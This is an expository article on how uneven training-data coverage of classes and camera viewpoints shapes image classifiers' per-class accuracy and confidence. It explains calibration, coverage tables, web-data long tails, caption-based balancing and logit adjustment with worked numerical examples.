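# Training data coverage and uneven image classifier performance across classes and viewpoints

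## Classes, viewpoints and what it means to cover them

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cup", "kettle" or "bowl". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from examples. People collect and label photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its labels agree with theirs. The photographs are rarely an even sample of the world. Some classes have far more of them than others, and people tend to photograph the objects in a class from the same few positions. *Ultimate3D* (2026), a project that teaches language models with image input about camera angles, describes real photographs as "strongly biased toward frontal, eye-level views". A classifier trained on such photographs can work well for some classes and viewing directions and badly for others. Identifying and explaining these differences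 requires precise terms for a classifier's output and a camera's position.

### From pixels to probabilities

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel (red, green and blue). A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one number for each class, the score or logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities p:

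pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here k is the class in question and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph scores of 4 for cup, 2 for bowl and 1 for hat. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so lowering every score by 3, to 1, −1 and −2, gives the same three probabilities. The probabilities also always add up to one, and none is set aside for "none of these", so a photograph of a bicycle would still have all its probability divided among cup, bowl and hat.

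Training usually lowers a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label, averaged over all training pictures. Each picture contributes one term to that average, which is the simplest reason the number of pictures of each kind matters.

Confidence is the probability that the softmax assigns to a label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the word for the largest probability, which belongs to the network's answer, while *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) defines it for any class. When the answer is wrong, the confidence in it differs from the confidence in the correct class. If the photograph above actually shows a bowl, the first is 0.844 and the second is 0.114.

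A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, to use the example that Guo and colleagues give, 80 should be correct. To measure departures from this, researchers sort n predictions into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, and take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

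ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Whether a classifier will be confidently wrong on an unfamiliar view has to be measured for each model, because calibration differs between architectures. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that a 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while an older 5-layer network's confidence had closely matched its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) identified model families that were both accurate and well calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer models were underconfident on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled web photographs. ConvNeXt, one of these newer models, was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, which came from underconfidence. An older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE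 of 0.038. When the test images moved away from the training images, confidence rose relative to accuracy in all the architectures, though much less in the newer ones, and ConvNeXt stayed underconfident.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) also doesn't show that a classifier can tell classes apart. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* points out that a classifier that ignores the image and always outputs the overall frequency of each class has an ECE of zero.

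Per-class accuracy is the share of test pictures of one class that the classifier labels correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of equal size, *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports 91.4% for automobiles and 62.5% for cats under ordinary training. The average across all ten classes is about 78%, which is far from the accuracy for either of these two.

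Invariance means that the output stays the same when something irrelevant to the class changes. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, score it for single units inside a network. They average a unit's activity for its preferred class at each viewpoint, scale the averages to lie between 0 and 1, and subtract the difference between the highest and lowest from 1, so a unit that responds equally at every viewpoint scores 1. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022) uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to measure how much transforming an image changes the network's whole output. Neither measure takes correctness into account, and even a classifier that labels every picture "cup" is perfectly invariant to viewpoint.

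### Viewpoint and pose

A viewpoint is the direction from which a camera sees an object, described by two angles called azimuth and elevation. Azimuth is the angle the camera travels as it circles the object. If a camera level with a cup starts at 0° with the handle pointing towards it, the handle sticks out to one side at 90°, the body of the cup hides it at 180°, and the camera is back where it started at 360°. Elevation changes as the camera rises while still aiming at the cup. It is 0° at the cup's own level and 90° straight above, where the camera sees a round rim with the handle sticking out.

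Pose is broader than viewpoint. It covers the object's rotation and position relative to the camera. For example, a camera held upright cannot reproduce the picture of an upside-down cup by circling an upright cup or rising above it. That picture requires a third angle, in-plane rotation, which turns the object within the picture like the hand of a clock. Three more numbers give the object's position. *ImageNet3D* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) records all six numbers for more than 86,000 objects in 200 categories, and counts in-plane rotation as part of the viewpoint. If a viewpoint is a direction, in-plane rotation fits better under pose, because rolling a camera about its line of sight does not change the direction.

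Azimuth also needs an agreed zero point, or "seen from the front" means something different for each class. In an earlier dataset, the spouts of taps and kettles pointed different ways in their reference positions, and Ma and colleagues realigned all 200 categories by shared parts, similar shapes and everyday notions of a front. No convention helps for some objects, such as dining tables that look alike from four sides. *PoseContrast* (2021), a method for estimating viewpoint, makes its largest errors on such symmetric objects.

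### The coverage table

With angles fixed, a training set can be summarized as a table with a row for each class and a column for each range of viewpoints. Each entry, called a class–viewpoint cell, contains n(y, v), the number of training pictures of class y taken from viewpoint range v. The counts below are invented for two classes, with azimuth divided into twelve 30° ranges and the front at 0°.

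| | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° | 120–150° | 150–180° | 180–210° | 210–240° | 240–270° | 270–300° | 300–330° | 330–360° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Kettle | 480 | 110 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 110 | 480 | 1,200 |

Of the 1,200 kettles, 960 face within 30° of the camera, and none are shown from the rear half of the circle. This gap is visible only in the individual cells, because the class totals are balanced and every column contains 100 pictures of cups, so no column total is zero.

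*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) defines the coverage of a combination of attribute values as the number of items that match it, and calls the combination uncovered if that number falls below a threshold. A combination is a maximal uncovered pattern if it is uncovered while every more general one is covered. "Kettle from behind" is such a pattern, since there are plenty of kettles and plenty of views from behind. The paper borrows its threshold of around 30 from a rule of thumb in statistics. By that standard, eight of the twelve kettle cells are uncovered, six because they are empty and two because they have only ten pictures each. But the rule comes from survey practice, and 30 photographs may not be enough for a neural network.

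The result also depends on how finely the circle is divided. Madan and colleagues use azimuth ranges of 18°, *PoseContrast* uses 15°, and *Ultimate3D* sorts azimuth into eight classes and elevation into three. If the circle above is divided into two halves, 0–180° and 180–360°, the kettle row becomes 600 and 600, which looks as even as the cup's. Finer divisions create many more cells to fill. Adding three ranges of elevation turns twelve cells per class into 36, and adding twelve ranges of in-plane rotation turns those into 432, most of which would be empty in any collection of ordinary size.

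### Even coverage and dense coverage

Coverage is even when every cell has the same number of examples, however few, and dense in a cell when there are enough examples that a new view lies close to one from training. One photograph of a cup in each of the twelve ranges would be even coverage, but it could leave gaps of nearly 60° between neighbouring photographs, so a new view could be almost 30° from the nearest one. The kettle row is badly uneven but dense at the front, where it has 16 pictures per degree.

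In *Representation Bias in Data*, Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2022) make a related distinction for datasets about people, between representation rate, which compares group sizes with each other, and data coverage, which requires a minimum number in each group. In a set of 1,000 records on men and women, a representation rate of 0.8 requires about 445 records from the smaller group, while a coverage threshold of 100 requires only 100. A minimum count is only a proxy for density, because a hundred near-identical photographs leave most of a cell without examples.

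*Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) makes the idea of closeness exact by calling a set of examples a δ-cover if every picture in the dataset is within distance δ of one of them. The smallest such δ is the covering radius, which is the largest distance from any picture to its nearest labelled example. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, proves that if this radius is smaller than the smallest distance between two pictures of different classes, then copying the label of the nearest example gets every picture in the dataset right. Real training sets seldom come close to meeting this condition. In his experiments on artificial data and handwritten digits, a smaller covering radius did not consistently go with a smaller gap between the loss on the whole pool and the loss on the labelled part. On the digits, choosing examples to reduce the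 *average* distance to the nearest labelled example gave better accuracy than choosing at random. Density is therefore a useful idea, but there is no agreed number for it, and it depends on how one measures the distance between two pictures.

The amount of data needed for coverage also grows quickly, because light, distance, colour and the shape of the particular cup vary as well as azimuth. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained networks to separate two simple artificial classes, with points drawn uniformly so that coverage was even. Going from 20 dimensions to 100 raised the number of points needed for reliable behaviour almost a hundredfold. At 500 dimensions, 10 million points were not enough.

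The harm a gap does depends on where it lies. Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment, adapted from earlier work, in which classifiers learn whether a point in a drawing falls inside the outline of a cat. The experimenters deleted all training points from a patch around one ear. The classifiers then drew the boundary straight across the gap, cutting off the ear, and missed 54% of the cat's points in that patch, compared with under 5% overall. Deleting the points from a patch far from the outline made a difference of only about 4%. By analogy, the empty kettle cells are most dangerous if a kettle seen from behind looks like another class on the list.

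### Inside and outside the training distribution

Dividing each count in the table by the grand total gives an estimate of the training distribution, the probability that a picture drawn the same way would land in each cell. A new picture is in-distribution if it comes from a cell with an appreciable share, and out-of-distribution if the training distribution would hardly ever produce it. A kettle seen from behind is out-of-distribution here, even though the training data contains other views of kettles and rear views of other objects. In their 2020 experiments, Madan and colleagues created such cases on purpose by removing one cell in each row and one in each column from training, then testing only on those cells. Every class and every viewpoint still appeared somewhere in the training data.

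The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) separates covariate shift, where the inputs change, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. In the table, a new class is a missing row and an unfamiliar view of a known class is an empty cell. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that the relation between input and label does not change under covariate shift. A kettle seen from behind is still a kettle, so the correct label is still among the classifier's classes.

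A cell can be empty by chance, even if people do sometimes photograph that class from that viewpoint. If 0.25% of the kettle photographs people take showed the kettle from a particular rear angle, a random sample of 1,200 kettle photographs would still include none from that angle about one time in twenty. A picture can also be unfamiliar when its cell has many examples. A photograph of a cup at 45° in thick fog, for instance, may resemble none of the 100 examples in its cell.

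### What an average hides

Test sets usually come from the same source as training sets, so the same views tend to be rare in both. Suppose 95% of test pictures show well-covered views, on which a classifier is right 98% of the time, and 5% show rare views, on which it is right 20% of the time. The average accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 20% = 94.1%. In a test of 10,000 pictures, the 9,500 common views produce 190 errors and the 500 rare views produce 400. The rare views therefore cause about two thirds of the errors, which the average accuracy does not show. If the same classifier were used on a robot that meets rare views half the time, its accuracy would drop to 59%.

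Overall calibration error can also hide poor performance on rare views. If this classifier had a confidence of 0.941 in every answer, its calibration error over the whole test would be zero, but its confidence on the rare views would exceed its accuracy by 74 percentage points.

This problem has occurred in medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the labels did not mark. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an algorithm to find subgroups in the test images for a classifier of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these subgroups, a wider range than across the groups in the patient records, though part of it may reflect how common the condition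 was in each subgroup. A coverage table can reveal a weak region only if its columns separate that region from the rest.

Three questions follow. The first is how far a classifier's accuracy and confidence fall in a cell with few training images, and whether examples from other classes or neighbouring angles make up for the shortage. The second is how to infer coverage from a model's responses when nobody has counted the training images. *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) moves a virtual camera around objects and records the output at each angle. It attributes the similar profiles of different networks to a bias in the ImageNet photographs they share, but it infers this bias from the networks' behaviour without counting the photographs. The third is when the data is the wrong explanation. CIFAR-10 has as many cats as automobiles, yet ordinary training still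 left a 29-point gap between the two classes.

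## How unevenly training photographs cover classes and viewpoints

Anyone with a labelled dataset can count the photographs in each class, such as cups. Counting them by viewpoint is harder because a photograph rarely comes with a record of the camera's position relative to the object, so a person or program has to estimate the angle from the picture.

### Canonical views

Palmer, Rosch and Chase showed in 1981 that people share a preference for certain views of an object, called canonical views. Mezuman and Weiss (2012), in *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, list four ways to find one: ask people to rate views, ask which view first comes to mind, ask which makes the best photograph, or measure which view people name fastest and with the fewest errors. The 1981 work suggested that all four lead to the same view. On a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), people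 rated a horse seen from the side and turned slightly 1.60 on average, and a horse seen from above 6.36.

Mezuman and Weiss tested for the same preference in web photographs. They searched Google Images for the twelve kinds of object in the 1981 experiments and grouped the top results by hand into similar views, using 400 pictures each for car, horse, shoe and steam iron and 100 each for the other eight. For eleven of the twelve, the largest group showed the canonical view or its mirror image. For the horse, it showed the second-highest-rated view. This is a direct count, but it is small and includes only pictures that ranked highly in Google's results.

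Sorting by hand can take hours per class, so for larger collections they looked for places where similar pictures crowd together. They described each picture by 512 numbers, its GIST descriptor, which record how strongly edges run in eight directions at four scales in each of 16 parts of the picture. Each picture xᵢ among n pictures then gets a density score:

f(xᵢ) = (1/n) Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

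A picture scores high when many others have similar descriptors, and σ sets how similar they must be. A program puts the highest-scoring picture and its nearest neighbours into a collage, and a person judges whether it shows a single view. In 10 of the 12 original categories, this method found the same most common view as sorting by hand. But the descriptor also responds to the background, and the highest-scoring pictures often had a plain white one.

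They then applied the method to ImageNet photographs of 606 categories and drew their conclusions from the categories that passed the human check. More than 60% had a side or frontal view as the canonical one, and 20% had an oblique view. These are shares of categories rather than photographs. A class in which 90% of the photographs share a view could produce the same peak as one in which 25% do, so the method cannot show what share of a class's photographs has each view. Of the 606 categories, 552 were mammals, so the percentages are limited evidence about furniture or tools.

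The most common views in the photographs often differed from those people see most in daily life. People usually look down at dogs, but photographers took many of the dog pictures from the dog's height. Pedestrians see cars from the side and drivers see them from behind, but the typical vehicle photograph showed an oblique view. Photographers of cats and apes strongly favoured the face. A robot's camera moving through a house may therefore often capture views that photographers seldom choose.

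Photographers also have habits that apply to every class. *Dissecting Image Crops* (2020) notes that they often centre the subject on purpose and generally hold the camera upright. An upright camera keeps in-plane rotation near zero for objects that stand upright.

### Datasets with pose labels

Tabulating coverage by viewpoint requires a viewing angle for every picture. PASCAL3D+ (2014) has pose labels for about 12,000 objects in 12 categories, ObjectNet3D (2016) has them for 57,000 objects in 100 categories, and ImageNet3D has them for 86,000 objects in 200 categories. To make ImageNet3D, Ma and colleagues chose a 3D model to represent each category and fixed its reference position. Thirty trained annotators then recorded each object's pose relative to that position.

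Even ImageNet3D, which averages 430 objects per category, has few objects per viewpoint. Splitting a category into twelve azimuth ranges leaves an average of about 36 objects in each, and splitting each of those into three elevation ranges leaves about 12. If most of the objects are seen from a few viewpoints, many others will have almost none.

Ma and colleagues' paper has no histogram of viewing angles, so it does not show which views dominate for a kettle or a car. They released the labels, though, so anyone could tabulate them to test claims like the one in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* about viewpoint bias in ImageNet. Many claims that a dataset lacks some view are inferred from model errors without checking the photographs.

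The choice of categories would distort the table, though. Ma and colleagues left out animals, clothes and food because a pose label needs a rigid object with a clear reference position. That excludes the mammals that make up most of Mezuman and Weiss's evidence, so the two sources barely overlap. Ma and colleagues also left out oscilloscopes because people nearly always photograph them from the front, which would make estimating their pose trivial. A histogram of the remaining categories would therefore make photographs look more varied than they are.

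Some peaks in the table would come from labelling rules. A plain bottle looks the same from every side, so the annotators always gave bottles an azimuth of zero. A sharp peak at 0° for bottles would therefore not show where photographers stood. The annotators also assumed that every photographed table faces the camera.

The labels also contain errors. Ma and colleagues showed people the old ObjectNet3D label and the new ImageNet3D label for the same picture, using 50 pictures from each of 16 categories. People preferred the new label 73% of the time on average, ranging from 56% for teapots and helmets to 94% for bicycles and backpacks. These results are a reason to distrust histograms made from the older labels, but they don't measure how many degrees either label is off.

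A program could label far more pictures than thirty people can, but how well this would work depends on its errors. Ma and colleagues' tests give some idea of their size. They trained several models to name an object and estimate its pose, using about half of the pictures, and tested them on the rest. ResNet-50, a standard network, had a median error of 28.6° overall, 14.5° for furniture and 88.5° for sports equipment. The best method had a median error of 23.7°. An azimuth error of 28.6° would put a picture in the wrong 30° cell about 95% of the time. A program trained on these labels would also learn the rule about bottles. The models tested were 2024 baselines, and a newer estimator would need similar testing on each class before its histogram could count as evidence.

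Finally, a network may train on altered versions of the pictures in a dataset. Many training procedures flip pictures from left to right at random, as Ma and colleagues did for their baselines. A flipped photograph of a car's left side looks much like a photograph of its right side, so a dataset with only left sides can still give the network both views.

### Classes in ImageNet and on the web

The people who built ImageNet chose a list of classes and then searched for pictures of each, so the classes in its widely used 1,000-class version are roughly equal in size. Mezuman and Weiss explain that the pictures came from search engines and that people then checked that each one showed the right object. Nobody told the checkers to choose particular views, so the viewpoints within each class still reflect photographers' preferences.

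Classes with the same number of photographs can also be covered unevenly, because some classes are more varied than others. Ma and colleagues dropped chimes from ImageNet3D because chimes vary too much in shape to share a reference position. A thousand photographs would cover chimes much less densely than a class of objects with one simple, standard shape.

Models like CLIP learn to match images with captions and can then classify a picture by comparing it with written class names. Developers train them on captioned pictures collected from the web, and nobody sets how many pictures each class gets. The data has a long tail, meaning that a few concepts have most of the examples and many concepts have few.

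In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) compiled 500,000 words and phrases from Wikipedia and WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and searched for each in web captions. They found 5.6 billion matches in the captions of 1.6 billion pictures. About 16,000 entries, or 3.2% of the list, had 94.5% of the matches, and 114,000 had none. These counts reflect how often people use a word as much as how often they photograph what it names. The most frequent entries were "of", with 120 million matches, and "in", with 107 million, and some of the entries without a match may name things that nobody can photograph.

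Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, counted how often each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes appears in several web datasets, including LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures. The classes are roughly equal in size in ImageNet, but their frequencies in the web datasets were extremely unequal, and the pattern was similar across those datasets.

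Matching by name requires a way to handle words with two meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. Wen and colleagues used LAIONet, a subset of LAION-400M containing only pictures whose captions are close enough to the intended class, as measured by CLIP's text encoder. A stricter cut-off should remove more wrong meanings, but they found that the remaining pictures were also more alike. The cut-off therefore affects both the size of a class and its apparent variety.

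Captions also omit much of what is visible. A photograph of a kettle on a stove might have the caption "Sunday morning". In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) therefore counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared by searching the captions and running an image-tagging model on the pictures. Their main count included a picture only if both methods found the concept. Over two thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the datasets. The rarest 290 included eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird.

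The caption and the picture shared no listed concept in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M, 17% in CC-12M and 36% in YFCC-15M, a collection from the photo site Flickr. These figures leave out partial mismatches, because a pair counts as a match if the caption and picture share one concept, even when the caption omits everything else in the picture.

Each method has its own errors. The caption search looked for each word of a multi-word concept separately, so a caption about a truck on fire could count as a "fire truck". The tagging model is itself a classifier, so it can have the same weakness that researchers want to explain. If it fails to recognise kettles from behind, it leaves them out of the count, and the dataset will appear to lack a view that it contains.

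Collecting more web data doesn't necessarily fill the gaps. Udandarao and colleagues compared concept frequencies in four datasets, ranging from 3 million to 400 million pictures, and found correlations between 0.63 and 0.97. A concept that is rare in one dataset tends to be rare in the others, even though the datasets used different methods to collect and filter pictures.

### Capping frequent concepts

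Developers can reduce the imbalance by discarding some pictures of common concepts. CLIP's makers reported using at most 20,000 pictures per search term, and Xu and colleagues reconstructed the procedure under the name MetaCLIP. If an entry has c matches and the cap is t, the entry selects each matching picture with probability

p = min(1, t / c)

With a cap of 20,000 matches per entry, an entry with 5,000 matches keeps all of them. The entry "photo", with 54 million matches, keeps about one in 2,700. A picture stays in the dataset if it is kept under at least one matching entry. If its caption matches two entries, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5 of being kept, the picture stays with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

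Xu and colleagues write that the cap leaves only 20,000 captions containing "photo". Their sampling rule implies a larger number, because it always keeps a caption that contains both "photo" and a rare word. The cap limits how many pictures are selected through one entry, but more pictures that match the entry can be selected through other words in their captions.

The cap still raises the rarer entries' share from about 6% of the matches to about half of the selections. The roughly 16,000 entries above the cap can account for at most 16,000 × 20,000 = 320 million selections, while the rarer entries account for around 300 million. The procedure reduced 1.6 billion pictures to 400 million, and a model trained on the smaller set was more accurate on ImageNet than one trained on all of them, at 65.5% against 61.9%.

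A higher cap produces a larger but less balanced dataset. Xu and colleagues started with a pool of 10.7 billion pictures. A cap of 20,000 left 1 billion, while a cap of 170,000 left 2.5 billion with a noticeably longer tail. A cap can only remove pictures, so it can't help entries that have none in the pool.

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, extended the procedure to more than 300 languages. They calculated a separate cap for each language, so that entries below the cap made up the same share of the original matches as in English, about 6%. A cap suited to English would be too high for a language with few pictures, and common concepts would crowd out rare ones. But with separate caps, the English word "cup" and its translations each have their own limit, so the total number of cup pictures depends on how many languages people used to describe them.

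All these caps apply to words. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) points out that balancing captions balances the pictures only if the captions describe them accurately, and that some real captions, such as "click to enlarge", do not. Its method therefore also groups the pictures by appearance and samples from each group.

Word counts and caps also do not account for viewpoint. If 80% of kettle photographs show the front, and their captions resemble those of the rest, about 80% will still show the front after capping. Sampling from groups of similar pictures could change that share if front and rear views fall into different groups, but the method cannot ensure this without viewpoint labels.

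## How the number of examples shapes a classifier's confidence

The counts in a coverage table reach a classifier's output through Bayes' rule. Let y be the class, v the viewpoint range and x the picture. If only one viewpoint range could have produced x, then for pictures drawn in the same way as the training set

p(y | x) ∝ p(y) · p(v | y) · p(x | y, v)

Here p(y) is the share of training pictures that belong to class y, p(v | y) is the share of that class's pictures that show viewpoint v, and p(x | y, v) is the probability that a picture of that class from that viewpoint looks like x. The sign ∝ means that each class's probability is its product divided by the sum of the products for all classes. If x could have come from several viewpoint ranges, each class's product uses the sum of p(v | y) · p(x | y, v) over those ranges. The first two factors multiply to n(y, v)/N, the number of training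 pictures of class y from viewpoint v divided by the total number of training pictures.

Training pushes the softmax output towards p(y | x), the probability of class y given image x in the training distribution, because the average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the two are equal. The output of a classifier that minimises this loss therefore depends on how often each class appears and how often each viewpoint appears within that class.

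### Laptops and mattresses

Suppose a training set has 1,000 laptops, 200 of which appear as flat rectangles seen from the front, and 200 mattresses, only 2 of which do. Suppose also that these 202 pictures look so alike that nothing in them favours either class. If the classifier gives all of them the same probability q of being a laptop, they contribute

−200 ln q − 2 ln(1 − q)

to the loss. This is smallest at q = 200/202, or 99%.

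The odds of 100 to 1 are the product of two ratios. There are 5 times as many laptops as mattresses, and the flat frontal view is 20 times as common among laptops (20%) as among mattresses (1%). Adding 800 mattresses with the same mix of viewpoints would balance the classes, which removes the factor of 5 but leaves the factor of 20. There would then be 10 flat frontal mattresses, and the classifier's best estimate of the probability that a flat frontal image shows a laptop would be 200/210, or 95%.

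A perfectly calibrated classifier can still make this kind of error. Among new pictures from the training source, 99% of the ones that look like this are laptops. But in a warehouse where half of the flat rectangles were mattresses, the classifier would misclassify half of them, and its confidence would still be 99%. A calibration test on pictures from the training source would not reveal the problem.

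The counts matter most when the picture is ambiguous. If a visible fabric texture made the picture 1,000 times as likely to come from a mattress as from a laptop, the odds would be 10 to 1 in favour of the mattress, even with 200 laptops and only 2 mattresses in the training data. The figure of 99% also describes an ideal classifier. A large network can use incidental details, such as a shadow, to fit all 202 training labels with a probability near one. The probability it gives "laptop" for a new flat rectangle could then differ noticeably from 200/202.

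Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) report a real confusion of this kind in *Not all Views are Created Equal*. LLaVA-1.5, a language model that uses CLIP to process images, described a mattress seen from an unusual angle as a computer. They attribute the error to the training data having many more closed laptops than mattresses from that viewpoint. The case illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it, because they did not count the training pictures and the model's answer was a caption without a softmax probability.

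They also separated two reasons for failure at unusual angles. They measured how much a model's internal features change between neighbouring views of an object, and labelled the 3% of views with the largest changes unstable. They split these into two clusters. One consisted mostly of accidental views, in which the camera's direction hides the object's shape, as when a painting is edge-on. They called the other cluster out-of-distribution, although they inferred this from the features and not from the number of training examples. On computer-generated views of household objects, CLIP had the correct label among its top five answers for 68.7% of stable views, 42.6% of out-of-distribution views and 3.0% of accidental views.

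In an accidental view, p(x | y, v) is similar for many classes, because a painting and a shelf can both look like a thin line. More side views of paintings would change the odds between the classes but wouldn't make the line any more informative about which object it is.

### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier can also be confident about a picture that resembles nothing in its training set, even though no training examples justify that confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network becomes highly confident as inputs move far from the data in almost any direction.

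A ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and ordinary weighted sums divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a straight-line function of the input. Now take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there. In that region the score of class k is

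f_k(αx) = α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed and ⟨v_k, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the input's values. The class with the largest weighted sum pulls ahead of the others in proportion to α. If two classes have sums of 0.3 and 0.1 and equal offsets a_k, the gap between their scores is 2 at α = 10 and 10 at α = 50, which gives confidences of 88% and 99.995%. As α grows without limit, the confidence approaches one. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights v_k in a region.

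Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides every score by the same constant. This slows the growth of a ReLU network's scores as inputs move away from the training data, but does not stop it. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the input's distance to each training example and shrink towards zero far from all of them. The softmax then gives each of K classes a probability near 1/K.

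The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and cannot be scaled forever, so the experiments are more informative about images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test pictures, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, and 0.825 on smoothed random noise. An even split among the ten classes would have given a confidence of 0.1. When Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for the input with the highest confidence, the average rose to 1.000.

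They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise and on the most misleading inputs near it. For CIFAR-10, this lowered the average confidence to 0.263 on images of house numbers and to 0.112 on the most misleading inputs near noise. It barely changed the average confidence on photographs of classrooms, which was 0.738 before and 0.745 after. An unfamiliar view of a kettle is much closer to an ordinary photograph than to noise, so this training might not help with it.

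*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network. Its proof guarantees that this class dominates the original ones as a scaled input moves away from the data, so confidence in "cup" or "kettle" cannot approach one far from the data. The guarantee does not cover a rear view that is only moderately far from the training pictures.

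When photographs differ from the training set in more ordinary ways, the results depend on the architecture. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that calibration worsened less under distribution shift in the newest models of 2021 than in earlier generations, and ConvNeXt stayed underconfident in tests by Hekler and colleagues. These models could still be overconfident in individual cells.

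### Correcting for class frequency

If the training set has too many pictures of one class for the intended use, one can remove the effect of p(y) from the scores. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, start from the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates of all classes. A rare class counts as much in this average as a common one. The classifier with the lowest balanced error picks the class with the largest p(x | y), which is proportional to p(y | x)/p(y). In terms of scores, division by p(y) becomes subtraction of its logarithm, so the rule is to choose the class with the largest

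f_y(x) − τ ln π_y

where f_y(x) is the score, π_y is the class's share of the training pictures and τ is a constant, equal to 1 in the basic version. If one class has 100 times as many pictures as another, the adjustment raises the rare class by ln 100 ≈ 4.6 relative to the common one. When the probability is 99% for the common class and 1% for the rare one, this shift makes them about equal.

In the laptop example the class ratio is 5 to 1, so the relative shift is ln 5 ≈ 1.6. This lowers the probability of a laptop from 99% to 95%, just as adding 800 mattresses would. The remaining gap of ln 20 ≈ 3.0 comes from viewpoint, and logit adjustment does not correct it. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) states that logit adjustment assumes p(x | y) is the same in training and in use. But p(x | y) is the sum of p(v | y) · p(x | y, v) over viewpoints v, so a change in how often each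 viewpoint occurs breaks this assumption.

Someone who knew the viewpoint could also subtract ln p(v | y), which would make the flat rectangle equally likely to be a laptop or a mattress. That would require viewpoint counts for every class, which few datasets have. The correction would also be right only where the two objects appear equally often from that view. In an office, a 99% probability of a laptop might be more accurate than 50%.

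Menon and colleagues also build the adjustment into training. They add τ ln π_y to each score inside the loss and leave it out during prediction. The added term accounts for the class ratio, so the network's own scores do not have to. With unlimited data and an ideal model, both versions give the lowest possible balanced error, but in a real network they can lead to different solutions.

The adjustment after training works properly only if the original softmax probabilities match the training distribution, which *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls the calibration assumption. If the scores are too extreme, subtracting 4.6 corrects too little, which is one reason Menon and colleagues allow τ to differ from 1. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the class counts can be the wrong thing to subtract, and estimates the effective class shares from the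 model's predictions instead. Its correction improved models from earlier long-tail methods by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with unequal classes, and by 0.4 to 1.7 points on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of wildlife photographs.

Two simpler corrections are less reliable. The first multiplies the loss on each picture by a number that is larger for rarer classes. But a large network can often fit every training picture almost perfectly, and multiplying losses near zero changes little. The second rescales the final layer's weights for each class, assuming that common classes end up with larger weights. Menon and colleagues found this pattern when they trained with momentum, a standard optimisation method. When they used another, Adam, weight size was either unrelated to class frequency or larger for rare classes.

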